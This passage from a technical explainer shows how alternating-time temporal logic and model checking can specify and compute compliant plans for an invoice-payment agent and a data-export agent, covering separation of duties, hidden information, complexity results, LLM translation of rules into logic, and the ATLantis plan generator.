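⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ (ok U (closed ∧ ok))

Bot now needs a single strategy that keeps the case in order until it closes and eventually closes it correctly. This requirement is weaker than requiring a payment, which Bot cannot guarantee. But Bot must still pay every invoice that gets two positive answers, because "ok" does not permit a hold in that case. Without the condition on "held", the shortest plan would be to hold every invoice immediately.

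In this model "ok" can fail only in closed cases, so the part before U has no effect unless the company adds a prohibition about open cases. For example, if approvers should see only invoices with verified bank details, the company can add "requested → verified" to "ok". Every plan must then check the account before asking for approval.

The formula does not constrain what happens after the case closes, which is harmless here because closed cases never change. If the finance department could reopen them, the company could write ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩(ok U (closed ∧ ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩G ok)). The inner ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ lets Bot choose a new strategy, but Bot can switch to it when the case closes, so the two strategies together form one executable plan.

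Switching doesn't help with duties that keep recurring. An export agent that runs for years may have to delete data whenever a customer asks, and never send data without consent. That takes ATL*:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ (G (sending → consent) ∧ G (asked → F deleted))

The closest ATL version of the second duty, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G(asked → ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F deleted), is true even if the agent keeps putting off the deletion, as long as it could always delete the data. A workflow that handles one invoice and then ends rarely needs ATL*, since the modeler can usually turn such duties into conditions on the final state.

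Strategy logic is needed when one strategy has to meet different demands against different behavior by the others. Ferrando and Malvone, in *Towards a Compositional and User-friendly tool for Multi-Agent Systems Verification*, explain that ATL handles strategies only implicitly, while strategy logic gives them names, quantifies over them and assigns them to players. Suppose the company lets Bot hold invoices for any reason, but still wants a plan that never pays wrongly and does pay if everyone cooperates. Write "safe" for paid → verified ∧ granted. The requirement is then

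∃x [ ∀y ∀z (Bot,x)(Approver,y)(Registry,z) G safe ∧ ∃y ∃z (Bot,x)(Approver,y)(Registry,z) F paid ]

Bot uses the same strategy x in both halves of the formula, while the approver and the registry may do anything in the left half and cooperate in the right half. Ferrando and Malvone report that model checking for full strategy logic is non-elementary, which means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time it takes. They also describe a fragment that is easier to check, with the same complexity as ATL*, but it allows only one temporal goal at a time, and this formula has two that share x. The company can get the same result in plain ATL by requiring a reason for every hold, as "ok" does.

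### Three assumptions about the approver

Whether the combined formula is true, and what plan comes out of it, depends on how the model treats the approver.

| Approver | Coalition | Result | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| may stay silent | Bot | false | none |
| chooses as the plan dictates | Bot, Approver | true | request, refuse, hold |
| must answer, either way | Bot | true | check and request, then pay or hold |

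If the approver may stay silent, the registry can confirm the account without the approver ever replying. Bot then has no permitted way to finish, because it can't pay without approval or hold the invoice without a reason. The negative result points to a gap in the company's process rather than a fault in Bot. The company could accept the lack of a reply as a reason to hold the invoice, instead of recording a refusal after a deadline.

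An engineer who just wants the formula to come out true might add the approver to the brackets instead:

⟨⟨Bot, Approver⟩⟩ (ok U (closed ∧ ok))

This is true even if the approver may stay silent, but the solver now chooses the approver's answer as well as Bot's actions. In its shortest plan, Bot requests approval, the approver refuses, and Bot holds the invoice. This plan takes three steps, doesn't involve the registry, and satisfies "ok" because a refusal is a valid reason to hold. It would reject every invoice the company receives. Changing the goal from "closed" to "paid" doesn't fix the formula, since the registry is still outside the coalition and may report a mismatch.

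In the intended reading, the approver is outside the brackets and must answer. Bot checks the account and asks for approval, pays if both answers are positive, and otherwise holds the invoice. The formula allows Bot to ask the two questions in either order, and both orders close the case within five steps, counting the answers. A solver may therefore return either plan unless the company adds a rule such as "requested → verified".

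It is still useful to check a coalition of all the agents. The formula ⟨⟨Bot, Registry, Approver⟩⟩(ok U (paid ∧ ok)) is true if the workflow can produce a correct payment. If it is false, the model or the rule is probably wrong, and there is little point in computing a plan for Bot alone.

### Separation of duties as a limit on power

The formulas so far describe what Bot should be able to do. Separation of duties, the principle that no one should control a sensitive process alone, concerns what Bot should *not* be able to do. ATL expresses that with a negation in front of the bracket:

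¬⟨⟨Bot, Registry⟩⟩ F paid

In words, Bot and the registry cannot force a payment, even together. Neither can force one alone, because removing members from a coalition never gives it more power. So it is enough to test the largest coalition that excludes the person whose consent the company requires.

With the raw payment tool, the formula is false because Bot can pay in its first step, and a better plan for Bot does not change that. The tool itself must accept a payment only when the bank details are verified and approval is granted. Adding this check to the model removes "pay" from eight of the nine open states where it was available to Bot and reduces the number of reachable states from 33 to 25. The formula is then true, because the approver can refuse. The real tool must perform the same check, or the formula will be true only in the model.

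A tool that rejects every payment would also pass this test, so the company should check that ⟨⟨Bot, Registry, Approver⟩⟩F paid is still true.

Because only one player has a choice in each state of this model, the negated formula is equivalent to ⟨⟨Approver⟩⟩G ¬paid, so the approver has a veto. The formula doesn't guarantee that the approver takes part in each decision. If the approval system treats silence as consent after a week, the formula remains true because the approver could still have refused in time, but payments can go out that nobody has looked at. To catch this, the model must distinguish "granted" from "lapsed", and the company must also check ⟨⟨⟩⟩G(paid → granted).

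For dual approval by two managers, Ana and Ben, each needs a veto:

¬⟨⟨Bot, Registry, Ana⟩⟩ F paid ∧ ¬⟨⟨Bot, Registry, Ben⟩⟩ F paid

Ana and Ben are two separate people in the formula because they are separate in the model. If Ana can log in to Ben's account, his actions should also be available to her in the model, which makes the first half of the formula false.

### Translating rules from English

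People state compliance rules in ordinary language, but every formal language takes expertise to use correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem. Even people with training make many mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked three groups in turn to translate English sentences into linear temporal logic, which shares the operators X, G, F and U with ATL but has no coalitions. The first group, 57 students, got 47% of the answers wrong. The second, 29 researchers with prior exposure to the logic, got 28% wrong, and the third, another 11 students, got 47% wrong.

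The most common error was leaving out "always", which can go unnoticed in a compliance rule. Without it, "paid → granted" applies only to the starting state, where nothing is paid, so the rule is true whatever Bot does later. When explaining formulas in English, half of the 57 students and nine of the later 11 treated U ("until") as if its second part never had to come true. Someone who misreads U this way would write ¬paid U granted for "no payment before approval" and be puzzled when the solver found no plan.

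Language models can also draft strategic formulas. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) built what they believe is the first dataset for translating English into ATL and ATL*. Two experts wrote 1,100 requirements with their formulas, and three annotators reviewed them. The researchers then tested two commercial models and four small open-weight models on 218 held-out requirements.

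| Model | Instructions only | With a few examples | Fine-tuned, with a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.694 | 0.856 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.611 | 0.843 | not tested |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 0.298 | 0.463 | 0.844 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.275 | 0.417 | 0.818 |

The numbers are the share of translations with the right meaning. After fine-tuning on 765 examples, Qwen-Coder-7B performed as well as GPT-5.4, within the uncertainty of about 0.06 from the small test set. This is useful to companies that don't want to send internal rules to an outside provider, because they can run a model of this size on their own machines. But even the best system got about one requirement in seven wrong, and the test sentences were written for the benchmark rather than taken from companies' rulebooks.

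Before fine-tuning, the open-weight models mostly made syntax errors that a model checker's parser would reject, either borrowing operators from other logics or writing malformed coalitions. The errors that remained after fine-tuning are more dangerous because the formulas look correct. Some sentences have two readings. For example, "every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may refer to each rover separately or to all of them as a team. The models often returned only one reading or merged the two. On the 31 ambiguous test sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 and Qwen-Coder-7B 0.63, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 on sentences with a single reading, though 31 sentences are too few to rank the models.

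The dual-approval rule "both managers can block a payment" is ambiguous. It may mean that each manager can block a payment alone, written ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩G ¬paid ∧ ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩G ¬paid, or that the two can block it together, written ⟨⟨Ana, Ben⟩⟩G ¬paid. If the payment tool accepts an approval from either manager, the second formula is true because both can refuse, but the first is false because Ana can release a payment that Ben opposes. A company that checked only the second formula would wrongly conclude that it has dual approval.

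The scores depend on another language model. Aruta and colleagues compared six models as judges with human experts, and the best, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with the experts on 81.8% of the audited translations. GPT-5.4, the strongest translator, agreed on only 56.9%, mainly because it rejected translations that had only renamed a proposition, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged", which the experts usually accepted. A solver would not accept a renamed proposition, because a formula must use the exact names in the model. A company should therefore give the translator its list of propositions and players along with the rule.

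Other work limits what the translator can write or helps people check the result. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) break the translation into questions with predefined answers. Their method covers only linear temporal logic, so it doesn't choose coalitions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, so that people without training in logic can compare the two. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

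People make mistakes even when reviewing a draft, though it is easier than writing one. When Greenman and colleagues asked participants to explain formulas in English, 15% to 24% of the answers were wrong. They suggest that people might have avoided some of these errors if the survey had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it. For "paid → granted", a reviewer would offer "Bot pays at once" as the run that should break the rule, see that it satisfies the formula, and notice the missing "always".

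## Computing the plan, with full and with hidden information

A solver needs only a game model and a formula. For the payment workflow, the formula is

⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ (ok U (closed ∧ ok))

Bot needs one strategy that closes every case and never closes one wrongly. The approver is not in the coalition named in the brackets but has to answer every request. Bot has a turn in nine open states, with three to five actions in each, so even this small model allows 103,680 tables that assign one action to each state. A solver starts from the cases that have ended correctly and works backward to the beginning, so it doesn't have to try the tables one by one.

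### Working backward from the end

Suppose the solver already knows some states from which Bot can finish correctly. Call this set Z. The solver can enlarge it by adding every state from which Bot can force the next state to be in Z. Alur and colleagues call this operation Pre:

Pre(A, Z) = the states in which every member of A has an action such that the next state is in Z, whatever the other players do

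In the payment model, only one player has a choice at a time, so Pre is easy to compute. On Bot's turn, one action that leads into Z is enough, but on anyone else's turn, all of that player's actions must lead into Z.

Let W be the set of all states in which the formula is true. It satisfies an equation in which W appears on both sides, known as a fixpoint equation:

W = [closed ∧ ok] ∪ ([ok] ∩ Pre(Bot, W))

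Square brackets around a formula stand for the set of states where it is true, ∪ joins two sets, and ∩ keeps the states they share. So a state belongs to W if the case has already closed correctly, or if nothing is wrong yet and Bot can force the case into W in one step. *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) gives the general form of this equation and notes that the answer is its smallest solution.

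The word "smallest" matters if the approver may stay silent. Take an invoice with verified bank details and an open request. A larger solution W of the equation can include this state, because granting, refusing and waiting then all lead into W, even though the approver could wait forever and the case would never close. The smallest solution excludes the state, because only the state's own membership in W would justify including it.

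The solver finds the smallest solution by starting with the goal and adding states until nothing changes:

```
function compute_plan(A, safe, goal):
    W := goal                        -- round 0
    plan := empty table
    repeat
        New := the states in safe, but not yet in W,
               from which A can force the next state into W
        for each state q in New:
            plan[q] := actions of A that force this
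        W := W ∪ New
    until New is empty
    return W, plan
```

For the payment workflow, A is Bot, "safe" is the set of states where "ok" is true, and "goal" is the set of correctly closed states. Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the loop must end. The formula is true at the start of a case if the starting state is in W. Otherwise, no strategy exists, and the company has to change the rule or the process.

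For an "always" formula, the solver works in the opposite direction, starting with every state that satisfies the rule and repeatedly deleting those from which the coalition cannot force the next state to stay in the set. For ⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩G ok, it starts with 21 states, the 15 open ones and the six correctly closed ones. It deletes none, because Bot can wait on each of its turns and the other players' answers never close a case. Bot can therefore keep the rule in all 21 states, but a plan for this formula may consist entirely of waiting.

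### Five rounds for the payment model

Round 0 contains six closed states. One is the payment with verified details and a granted approval, and the other five are holds that follow a mismatch or a refusal. The remaining 12 closed states, eight wrong payments and four holds without a reason, never enter W. The table below lists each state's bank details first and its approval second.

| Round | New states | States that enter | Why they enter |
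|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | (verified, granted) | Bot can pay. |
| | | (verified, refused), (unchecked, refused), (mismatched, none), (mismatched, granted), (mismatched, refused) | Bot can hold. |
| 2 | 4 | (verified, requested), (mismatched, requested) | Both of the approver's answers lead to round 1. |
| | | (pending, granted), (pending, refused) | Both of the registry's answers lead to round 1. |
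| 3 | 2 | (verified, none) | Bot can request approval. |
| | | (unchecked, granted) | Bot can check the account. |
| 4 | 2 | (pending, none) | A mismatch leads to round 1, a match to round 3. |
| | | (unchecked, requested) | A refusal leads to round 1, a grant to round 3. |
| 5 | 1 | (unchecked, none) | Bot can check or request. |

The worst case determines the round in which (pending, none) enters. If the registry reports a mismatch, Bot can hold the invoice immediately. If it reports a match, Bot still needs approval, and (verified, none) enters only in round 3. Since the registry could give either answer, (pending, none) enters only in round 4.

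All 15 open states end up in W, including the starting state (unchecked, none), so the formula is true. A state's round number is also the largest number of steps a case can still take from that state under the plan. From the starting state, the maximum is five steps: Bot checks, the registry answers, Bot requests, the approver answers, and Bot pays or holds.

The plan consists of the actions the solver recorded on Bot's turns. In the starting state it recorded both "check" and "request", and either will do. If the company chooses "check", the plan is:

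1. Check the bank details.
2. If they don't match, hold the invoice.
3. If they match, request approval.
4. If the approver grants it, pay. Otherwise, hold the invoice.

This covers five of Bot's nine open states. The other four never occur in a case that follows the plan from the start, but their table entries are useful when Bot takes over a case that someone else has begun. For example, if a clerk obtained approval before handing over an invoice with unchecked bank details, the state is (unchecked, granted) and Bot's planned action is to check them.

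### Why the plan finishes

The solver records an action for a state when that state first enters W. At that point W contains only states from earlier rounds, so the recorded action must lead to one of them. When another player moves, the next state is also from an earlier round, because the current state could enter W only if all of that player's actions led to earlier rounds. Each step therefore lowers the round number by at least one. A case that starts in round 5 must reach round 0, where it is correctly closed, within five steps.

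If Bot were told only to stay inside W, it might never finish the case. In (verified, none), it could wait forever without leaving W, because the case can still finish from that state. "Request", by contrast, takes the case from round 3 to round 2.

The guarantee limits the number of steps, not the hours they take. If the approver has a week to answer, the five steps may take more than a week. The guarantee also depends on the other players taking their turns, which is an assumption of the model. If the approver may stay silent, (verified, requested) and (mismatched, requested) are not added to W in round 2. The states that depend on them are not added either, so the starting state never enters W.

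### Earlier planning with ATL

Researchers had the idea of planning by model checking long before companies had AI agents. Giunchiglia and colleagues turned planning problems into model-checking problems for the older logic CTL, and van der Hoek and Wooldridge built on that work using ATL. Because an ATL formula names a coalition, the same method can produce a joint plan for a particular group of players.

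Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added an operator K to ATL to express goals about knowledge. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F Kₐφ means that the coalition A can make sure that player a eventually knows φ. Their test case had two trains, a tunnel with room for only one of them, and a controller that sets the lights. A train in the tunnel knows that the other one isn't, but a train outside doesn't know whether the other is inside. The two trains and the controller can together make sure that a given train knows the other isn't in the tunnel. No smaller group can, because it can't guarantee that the given train gets into the tunnel.

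MOCHA, an early model checker for ATL, checked these properties. It could report that a strategy existed but could not output the strategy itself.

Two years later, Jamroga's *Strategic Planning through Model Checking of ATL Formulae* adapted the model-checking algorithm to return the plan as well. Like the pseudocode above, his version attaches the successful actions to each state as it enters the set, and it ignores any further actions found for that state in later rounds. The progress guarantee depends on ignoring these later actions. Once (verified, none) is in W, taking "wait" there also leads to a state in W, because it leads back to (verified, none). An algorithm that replaced old entries with new ones could therefore return a plan that waits there forever.

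In Jamroga's example, a rocket has to carry cargo from London to Paris. Three agents, x, y and z, have different skills, and the algorithm computes what each coalition can achieve. Agent x alone can guarantee delivery only if the cargo is already in Paris, because the other two can stop x from unloading it. With y's help, x can deliver cargo from London if the rocket has fuel. With z, which can refuel the rocket, x has a plan for all 12 states of the model.

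The algorithm returns a plan only if the formula begins with a coalition bracket. The company writes separation of duties as ¬⟨⟨Bot, Registry⟩⟩F paid, which begins with a negation, so the solver can confirm that Bot and the registry cannot force a payment but doesn't return the approver's way of stopping one. The company has to ask for that plan with ⟨⟨Approver⟩⟩G ¬paid.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge could express what a player knows, and their algorithm still ran in polynomial time. But their definition lets a player's strategy use the whole state, including facts hidden from that player. Lomuscio and Raimondi recount the criticism this drew. The issue also matters for AI agents, which often have to act before they know all the relevant facts.

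### When the agent cannot see a fact

In the export workflow, such a fact is whether a file is clean or contains personal data. Bot has to send the file to an outside recipient and can find out which kind it is only by scanning it. Bot must redact any personal data before sending the file, but must send a clean file unredacted because redaction would remove figures the recipient needs.

Four facts with two values each describe the case: the file is clean or personal, scanned or not, redacted or not, and open or sent. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. While the file is open, Bot can redact it once, send it or wait. It can also scan the file once, but only before redacting. Nobody can undo a redaction. Since the file's content is settled before Bot begins, there are two starting states, one clean and one personal. With ↔ for "exactly when", the requirement is

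⟨⟨Bot⟩⟩ F (sent ∧ (personal ↔ redacted))

A solver that ignores hidden information finds this formula true in both starting states. Four sent states satisfy the goal. Round 1 adds four open states from which Bot can send the file correctly, and round 2 adds two in which Bot must redact first. The solver never adds the last two open states, in which Bot has already redacted a clean file. The middle columns below show the resulting plan.

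| What Bot sees | Plan if the file is clean | Plan if it is personal | Plan Bot can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| not scanned, not redacted | send | redact | scan |
| not scanned, redacted | none exists | send | never arises |
| scanned, not redacted | send | redact | send if clean, redact if personal |
| scanned, redacted | none exists | send | send (the file is personal) |

The solver's plan never scans a file, because the solver assumes that Bot already knows the content and a scan would waste a step. The plan satisfies the formula for a player who sees everything. At the start, it has Bot send a clean file and redact a personal one, but the two cases look the same to Bot. If the software reads the "clean" row for every new file, personal data will leave the company unredacted.

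Bot needs a *uniform strategy*, one that prescribes the same action in all situations Bot cannot tell apart. Before a scan, it must therefore choose the same action for clean and personal files. Scanning is the only action that works, because sending would expose personal data, redacting would damage clean files, and waiting would never finish the task. After the scan, Bot can tell the files apart, so it can send a clean file as it is and redact a personal one before sending it. This plan takes one step more than the plan for a player with full information.

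There are 2,304 tables that assign one action to each of the 16 states. If Bot must take the same action in states that look the same to it, 288 remain. Only four of these work from both starting states, and they differ only in situations that never arise.

A uniform strategy can still succeed by luck. "Always send at once" and "always redact, then send" are both uniform; the first succeeds if the file is clean, and the second if it is personal. A solver that tested each starting state separately could therefore find the formula true in both without finding a plan that scans the file. To prevent this, a single strategy has to work from every starting state that Bot considers possible. Lomuscio and Raimondi's method imposes this requirement by fixing one uniform version of the player and testing the formula on the resulting model.

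The backward calculation cannot make this check, because it chooses an action for each state separately. In the export model, it accepts the clean starting state because Bot can send and the personal one because Bot can redact, without checking whether Bot can do each in the right state. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) states the general result that the fixpoint method for full information does not carry over to hidden information.

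### Replacing a hidden fact with another player's choice

A modeller can often avoid the problem by describing only what Bot can see. The payment model already does this by letting the registry choose its answer when Bot asks.

The same change works for the export model. The modeller removes the file's content and adds a player, the scanner, which chooses "clean" or "personal" in the same step as Bot's scan. The scan result now has three values: none, clean and personal. Redaction and sending have two values each, so the model has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, all fully visible to Bot. Sending an unscanned file now counts as a breach, since the file could contain personal data.

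An ordinary solver then returns the right plan. Round 1 contains the open files that Bot can send correctly, which are the unredacted clean file and the redacted personal file. Round 2 adds the personal file that Bot still has to redact. Round 3 adds the starting state, with "scan" as its action, because both possible results lead to earlier rounds.

Both versions of the model assume the scan is always right. If the scanner can report a personal file as clean, no plan can guarantee that every file goes out in the right form. Bot could protect all personal data by redacting every file, but that would damage the clean ones. The company has to either accept that damage or require only that Bot act on the scanner's result.

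The change works here because Bot is the only player who lacks information. If the coalition consisted of two agents, one that sees the scan results and one that sees the recipient's contract, no single description would contain exactly what each of them sees. The modeller would then have to keep the hidden facts in the model and use a solver for uniform strategies.

### What the calculation costs in theory

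Computer scientists classify problems by how the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. For ATL, the classification depends on how the company describes the model, what the players can see and what they can remember.

| Model and players | Cost of checking an ATL formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| full list of states and transitions, full information | linear time | Twice as many transitions take about twice as long. |
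| compact description in a modelling language, full information | EXPTIME-complete | The work can multiply with every fact added. |
| full list, hidden information, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | No known method avoids exponential work in the worst case. |
| hidden information, unlimited memory | undecidable | No program can answer correctly for every model. |

Alur and colleagues show that when the model is given as a full list of states, the calculation time grows in proportion to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. A transition is one combination of the players' actions in one state. The payment model has 63 transitions, few enough for a person to do the calculation on paper in a handful of rounds.

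The number of transitions can grow much faster than the number of states. Jamroga and Dix, in *Model Checking Abilities of Agents*, warn that the size of a model is usually exponential in the number of agents. If ten reviewers can each approve, refuse or wait in the same step, a single state has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 transitions. The problem is Δ₃ᴾ-complete when its size is measured by states and agents instead of transitions, and no known method solves it quickly. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, establish the complexity for models in which the number of agents can vary, and correct some earlier results. A designer can avoid much of this growth by letting agents take turns wherever the order doesn't matter. If the ten reviewers answer one after another, each state has only three transitions, although the model needs extra states to record whose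 turn it is.

A deadline in the approval system keeps both the plan and its computation simpler. A company that cannot set a deadline could instead add the fairness condition that the approver always answers eventually. For a common type called weak fairness, Alur and colleagues give a bound on computation time that grows with the square of the number of transitions and the cube of the number of fairness conditions. The plan may also need to remember earlier steps, so a table with one action per state may no longer be enough.

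**Compact descriptions.** In practice, the solver builds the states from a short file, such as the ISPL file for the payment model. In *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge proved that checking ATL against descriptions in a simplified version of MOCHA's language is EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, every method needs time exponential in the length of the description.

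A file with n yes/no variables can represent 2ⁿ states. Ten more yes/no facts would add perhaps a few dozen lines to the payment file, but could turn its 33 states into 33,792. A designer therefore can't judge much about how long the solver will run from the length of the file. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga explain in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* that the solver has to unfold at least part of a compact description to check it.

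Solvers reduce the work by representing sets of states as Boolean expressions. For example, one short expression can describe every open case with a refused approval, however many states that covers. This works well on regular models but doesn't improve the worst case. In *Easy Yet Hard*, Jamroga cautions that theoretical results are often far from the computation needed in practice, so a designer also needs measured running times.

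With hidden information and no memory, each player's action depends only on what it can see now. Malvone's *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) lists model checking in this case as Δ₂ᴾ-complete, and Jamroga and Dix give the same result in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*. This means that a fast program could solve the problem if it could consult a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

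Uniform strategies are easier to check than to find. A proposed strategy fixes all the coalition's choices, so the solver only has to check that every remaining run is correct. But the number of candidates can be very large. The export model has 288, while an agent that can distinguish 20 situations, with four actions in each, has 4²⁰, or about a trillion. Adding a hidden fact can therefore make the problem harder to solve than adding a visible one. It helps to hide only facts that the agent lacks when it decides, and to replace hidden facts with another player's choice where possible.

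Malvone also describes *natural strategies*, which are ordered lists of rules. The player uses the first rule whose condition is true. For an open file, Bot's export plan needs only three:

1. If you know the file is personal and it isn't redacted, redact it.
2. If you have scanned the file, send it.
3. Otherwise, scan it.

A solver can search for strategies up to a given length, and a privacy officer can read three rules more easily than a table with one row for every situation. Checking ATL for natural strategies without memory is again Δ₂ᴾ-complete, so writing strategies as short lists of rules doesn't make the worst case easier. With memory, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete but is still decidable.

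**Hidden information with unlimited memory.** A player with *perfect recall* may base its action on everything it has seen. With full information, this adds nothing to what a coalition can guarantee in ATL, because the current state is enough. With hidden information, past observations can reveal something the current one doesn't, and checking what a coalition can guarantee becomes undecidable. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

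They start from the fact that no program can decide, for every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), whether it will eventually halt. For each machine, they build a game with three players. Players 1 and 2 form the coalition, and each sees only one proposition, which the other can't see. Player 3 sees everything and chooses between branches of the game. The branches that exist after a given number of steps represent the cells of the machine's tape.

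When two histories look the same to player 1, it has to act the same way in both, which ties the contents of one cell to those of the next. Player 2 links cells in the same way. If the two players' actions don't match the machine's next step, the game enters an error state. The coalition can therefore satisfy ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could check this formula for every game could also solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

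The formula in the proof is an ordinary prohibition, and the coalition has only two members. A company could easily write a similar formula for two agents that see different records and must together never break a rule. The result means that any tool for this setting must limit the models or the strategies it accepts, or sometimes return no answer, although a solver may still succeed on that company's workflow.

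The simplest restriction is to limit the length of a case. The proof relies on runs of unlimited length, because a Turing machine may keep using more tape. If every invoice must close within 20 steps, there are finitely many histories and strategies, so a program can in principle try every strategy, though there may be far too many to try in practice.

A strategy's memory can also be limited. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) reports that checking strategies with bounded memory is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than checking strategies with none. In a workflow, the modeller can put the memory into the state. If Bot should remind a silent approver twice before passing the case to someone else, a visible fact with the values "no reminder", "one reminder" and "two reminders" is enough. The export model likewise stores the scan result in the state,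 because Bot would have to remember a result that was shown only once.

A third option is to restrict what each agent can see. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that the problem becomes decidable again for some classes of models, including those with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the players below it see. Two export agents would satisfy this if the second could read all of the first agent's records as well as its own. If each has records the other cannot read, they cannot be ranked, and the company would have to let one agent read the other's records or limit the agents' memory.

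## What ATLantis does and what its plans guarantee

ATLantis converts a model checker's strategy, which lists states and actions, into plans that belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents can execute. The BDI design is much older than language-model agents. Léveillé developed the tool at Carleton University in Ottawa and presented it in 2025 at GandALF, a symposium on games, automata, logics and formal verification.

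A BDI agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires, which are its goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for such agents, a plan consists of a goal, a condition called a guard, and a sequence of actions. A payment plan could look like this:

```
+!close_invoice :
    bank(verified) & approval(granted) & status(open)
    <- pay.
```

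The agent considers this plan only while it has the goal of closing the invoice and adopts it only if it believes all three facts in the guard. Programmers usually write AgentSpeak plans by hand, which Léveillé describes as tedious and highly error-prone.

### One plan for every state of knowledge

An agent could run a solver again after each new observation, but it might then have to wait a long time before acting. ATLantis computes all the plans in advance, one for each thing the agent might know. This works only in what Léveillé calls an epistemic environment, where the game model stays the same and only the agents' knowledge changes. The tool works in five steps:

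1. It reads an ISPL file that contains the game model and one or more ATL formulas as goals.
2. The user chooses the agent that needs plans, sets the agents' own variables, and can fix any environment variable that always starts with the same value. The user can also name a follow-up goal and tell the tool to skip uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all situations the agent can't tell apart.
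3. For each goal, the tool goes through every way of dividing the remaining environment variables into known and unknown ones. A known variable has a single value, and an unknown one has a range of at least two.
4. For each combination, it writes the matching starting states into the file and runs MCMAS. It asks for a uniform strategy, unless the user has skipped these, and then for any strategy at all. If MCMAS finds neither, the tool looks for a plan it has already made for one of the possible cases.
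5. It writes the result as an AgentSpeak plan whose guard lists the known values and the ranges.

Only one guard matches any combination of values and ranges, so the agent never has to choose between plans.

The guards treat each variable separately, so they can't express every kind of knowledge. Suppose Bot knows that exactly one of two managers has approved an invoice, but not which one. The closest guard leaves each manager's approval open, so it also allows for both or neither having approved. A plan for that guard must handle these two cases even though Bot has already ruled them out, and such a plan may not exist.

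### The Goldseeker test

The only published test of ATLantis is a small game called Goldseeker. Two agents, BA and RA, start at random positions on a grid of four rows and three columns with some obstacles. They know where the treasure is but not always where they are. Each agent can see along its row and column until an obstacle blocks the view. To get the treasure, both must mine it while standing on its square, and each can mine only once.

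The goal formula has both agents in its brackets and requires them to reach the treasure without having mined, at a point where they can take it in the next step. ATLantis generated 11,025 plans for BA. Léveillé reports that the results for the game took just under five minutes but doesn't say whether this includes RA's plans.

Léveillé then follows the agents from one starting position. BA sees an obstacle to its east, which means it is on one of two squares. It moves down, sees another obstacle to the east, and can now tell where it is. After each observation, both agents drop their plans, select new ones and carry out the first action. Léveillé describes four such rounds and reports that the agents eventually mine the treasure together. The example shows that agents can use the generated plans, but a single starting position is little evidence of how often the plans succeed.

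### How the number of plans grows

A variable with l possible values can be known in l ways. If it is unknown, its range can be any set of two or more values, which gives 2ˡ − 1 − l possibilities. The total is 2ˡ − 1. ATLantis combines the variables in every possible way, so the number of plans per goal is

N = (2^l₁ − 1) × (2^l₂ − 1) × … × (2^lₙ − 1)

In Goldseeker, the variables are each agent's row, which has four possible values, and column, which has three. The formula gives 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 plans, the number reported. Only 144 of these are for an agent that knows both agents' positions. The paper itself gives only an upper bound on the number of iterations, O(|G| · |V| · 2^(l|V|)), for |G| goals and |V| variables with at most l values each.

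For the 33-state payment model, the formula gives 15 × 15 × 7 = 1,575 plans, or 225 if the user fixes the status as "open". A more realistic payment might involve eight facts:

| Fact | Possible values | Number of values | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | small, medium, large | 3 | 7 |
| Bank details | unchecked, pending, verified, mismatched | 4 | 15 |
| Approval | none, requested, granted, refused | 4 | 15 |
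| Status | open, paid, held | 3 | 7 |
| Goods received | none, some, all | 3 | 7 |
| Duplicate invoice | yes, no | 2 | 3 |
| Sanctions screening | not done, clear, match | 3 | 7 |
| Second approval | none, granted, refused | 3 | 7 |

These facts have 7,776 combinations of values, but ATLantis would generate 11,344,725 plans for each goal. That is 1,029 times as many as in Goldseeker, so generating them at the same rate would take about 3.6 days.

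This estimate is an illustrative calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that the five minutes covered only BA's 11,025 plans, that the user fixes none of the eight facts, and that each MCMAS run takes as long as it did in Goldseeker. If the five minutes also covered RA's plans, the payment would take about 1.8 days. Searching for uniform strategies, which the test skipped, would add time.

Most of the plans are for gaps in Bot's knowledge that never occur in a well-run payment system. For example, Bot normally knows the invoice amount. If only the screening result and the second approval could be unknown, 864 × 7 × 7 = 42,336 plans would be enough, and computing them would take about 19 minutes. ATLantis lets users fix a variable's value but not declare that the agent will always know it, so a company would have to change the program to compute only these plans.

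### Plans that guess

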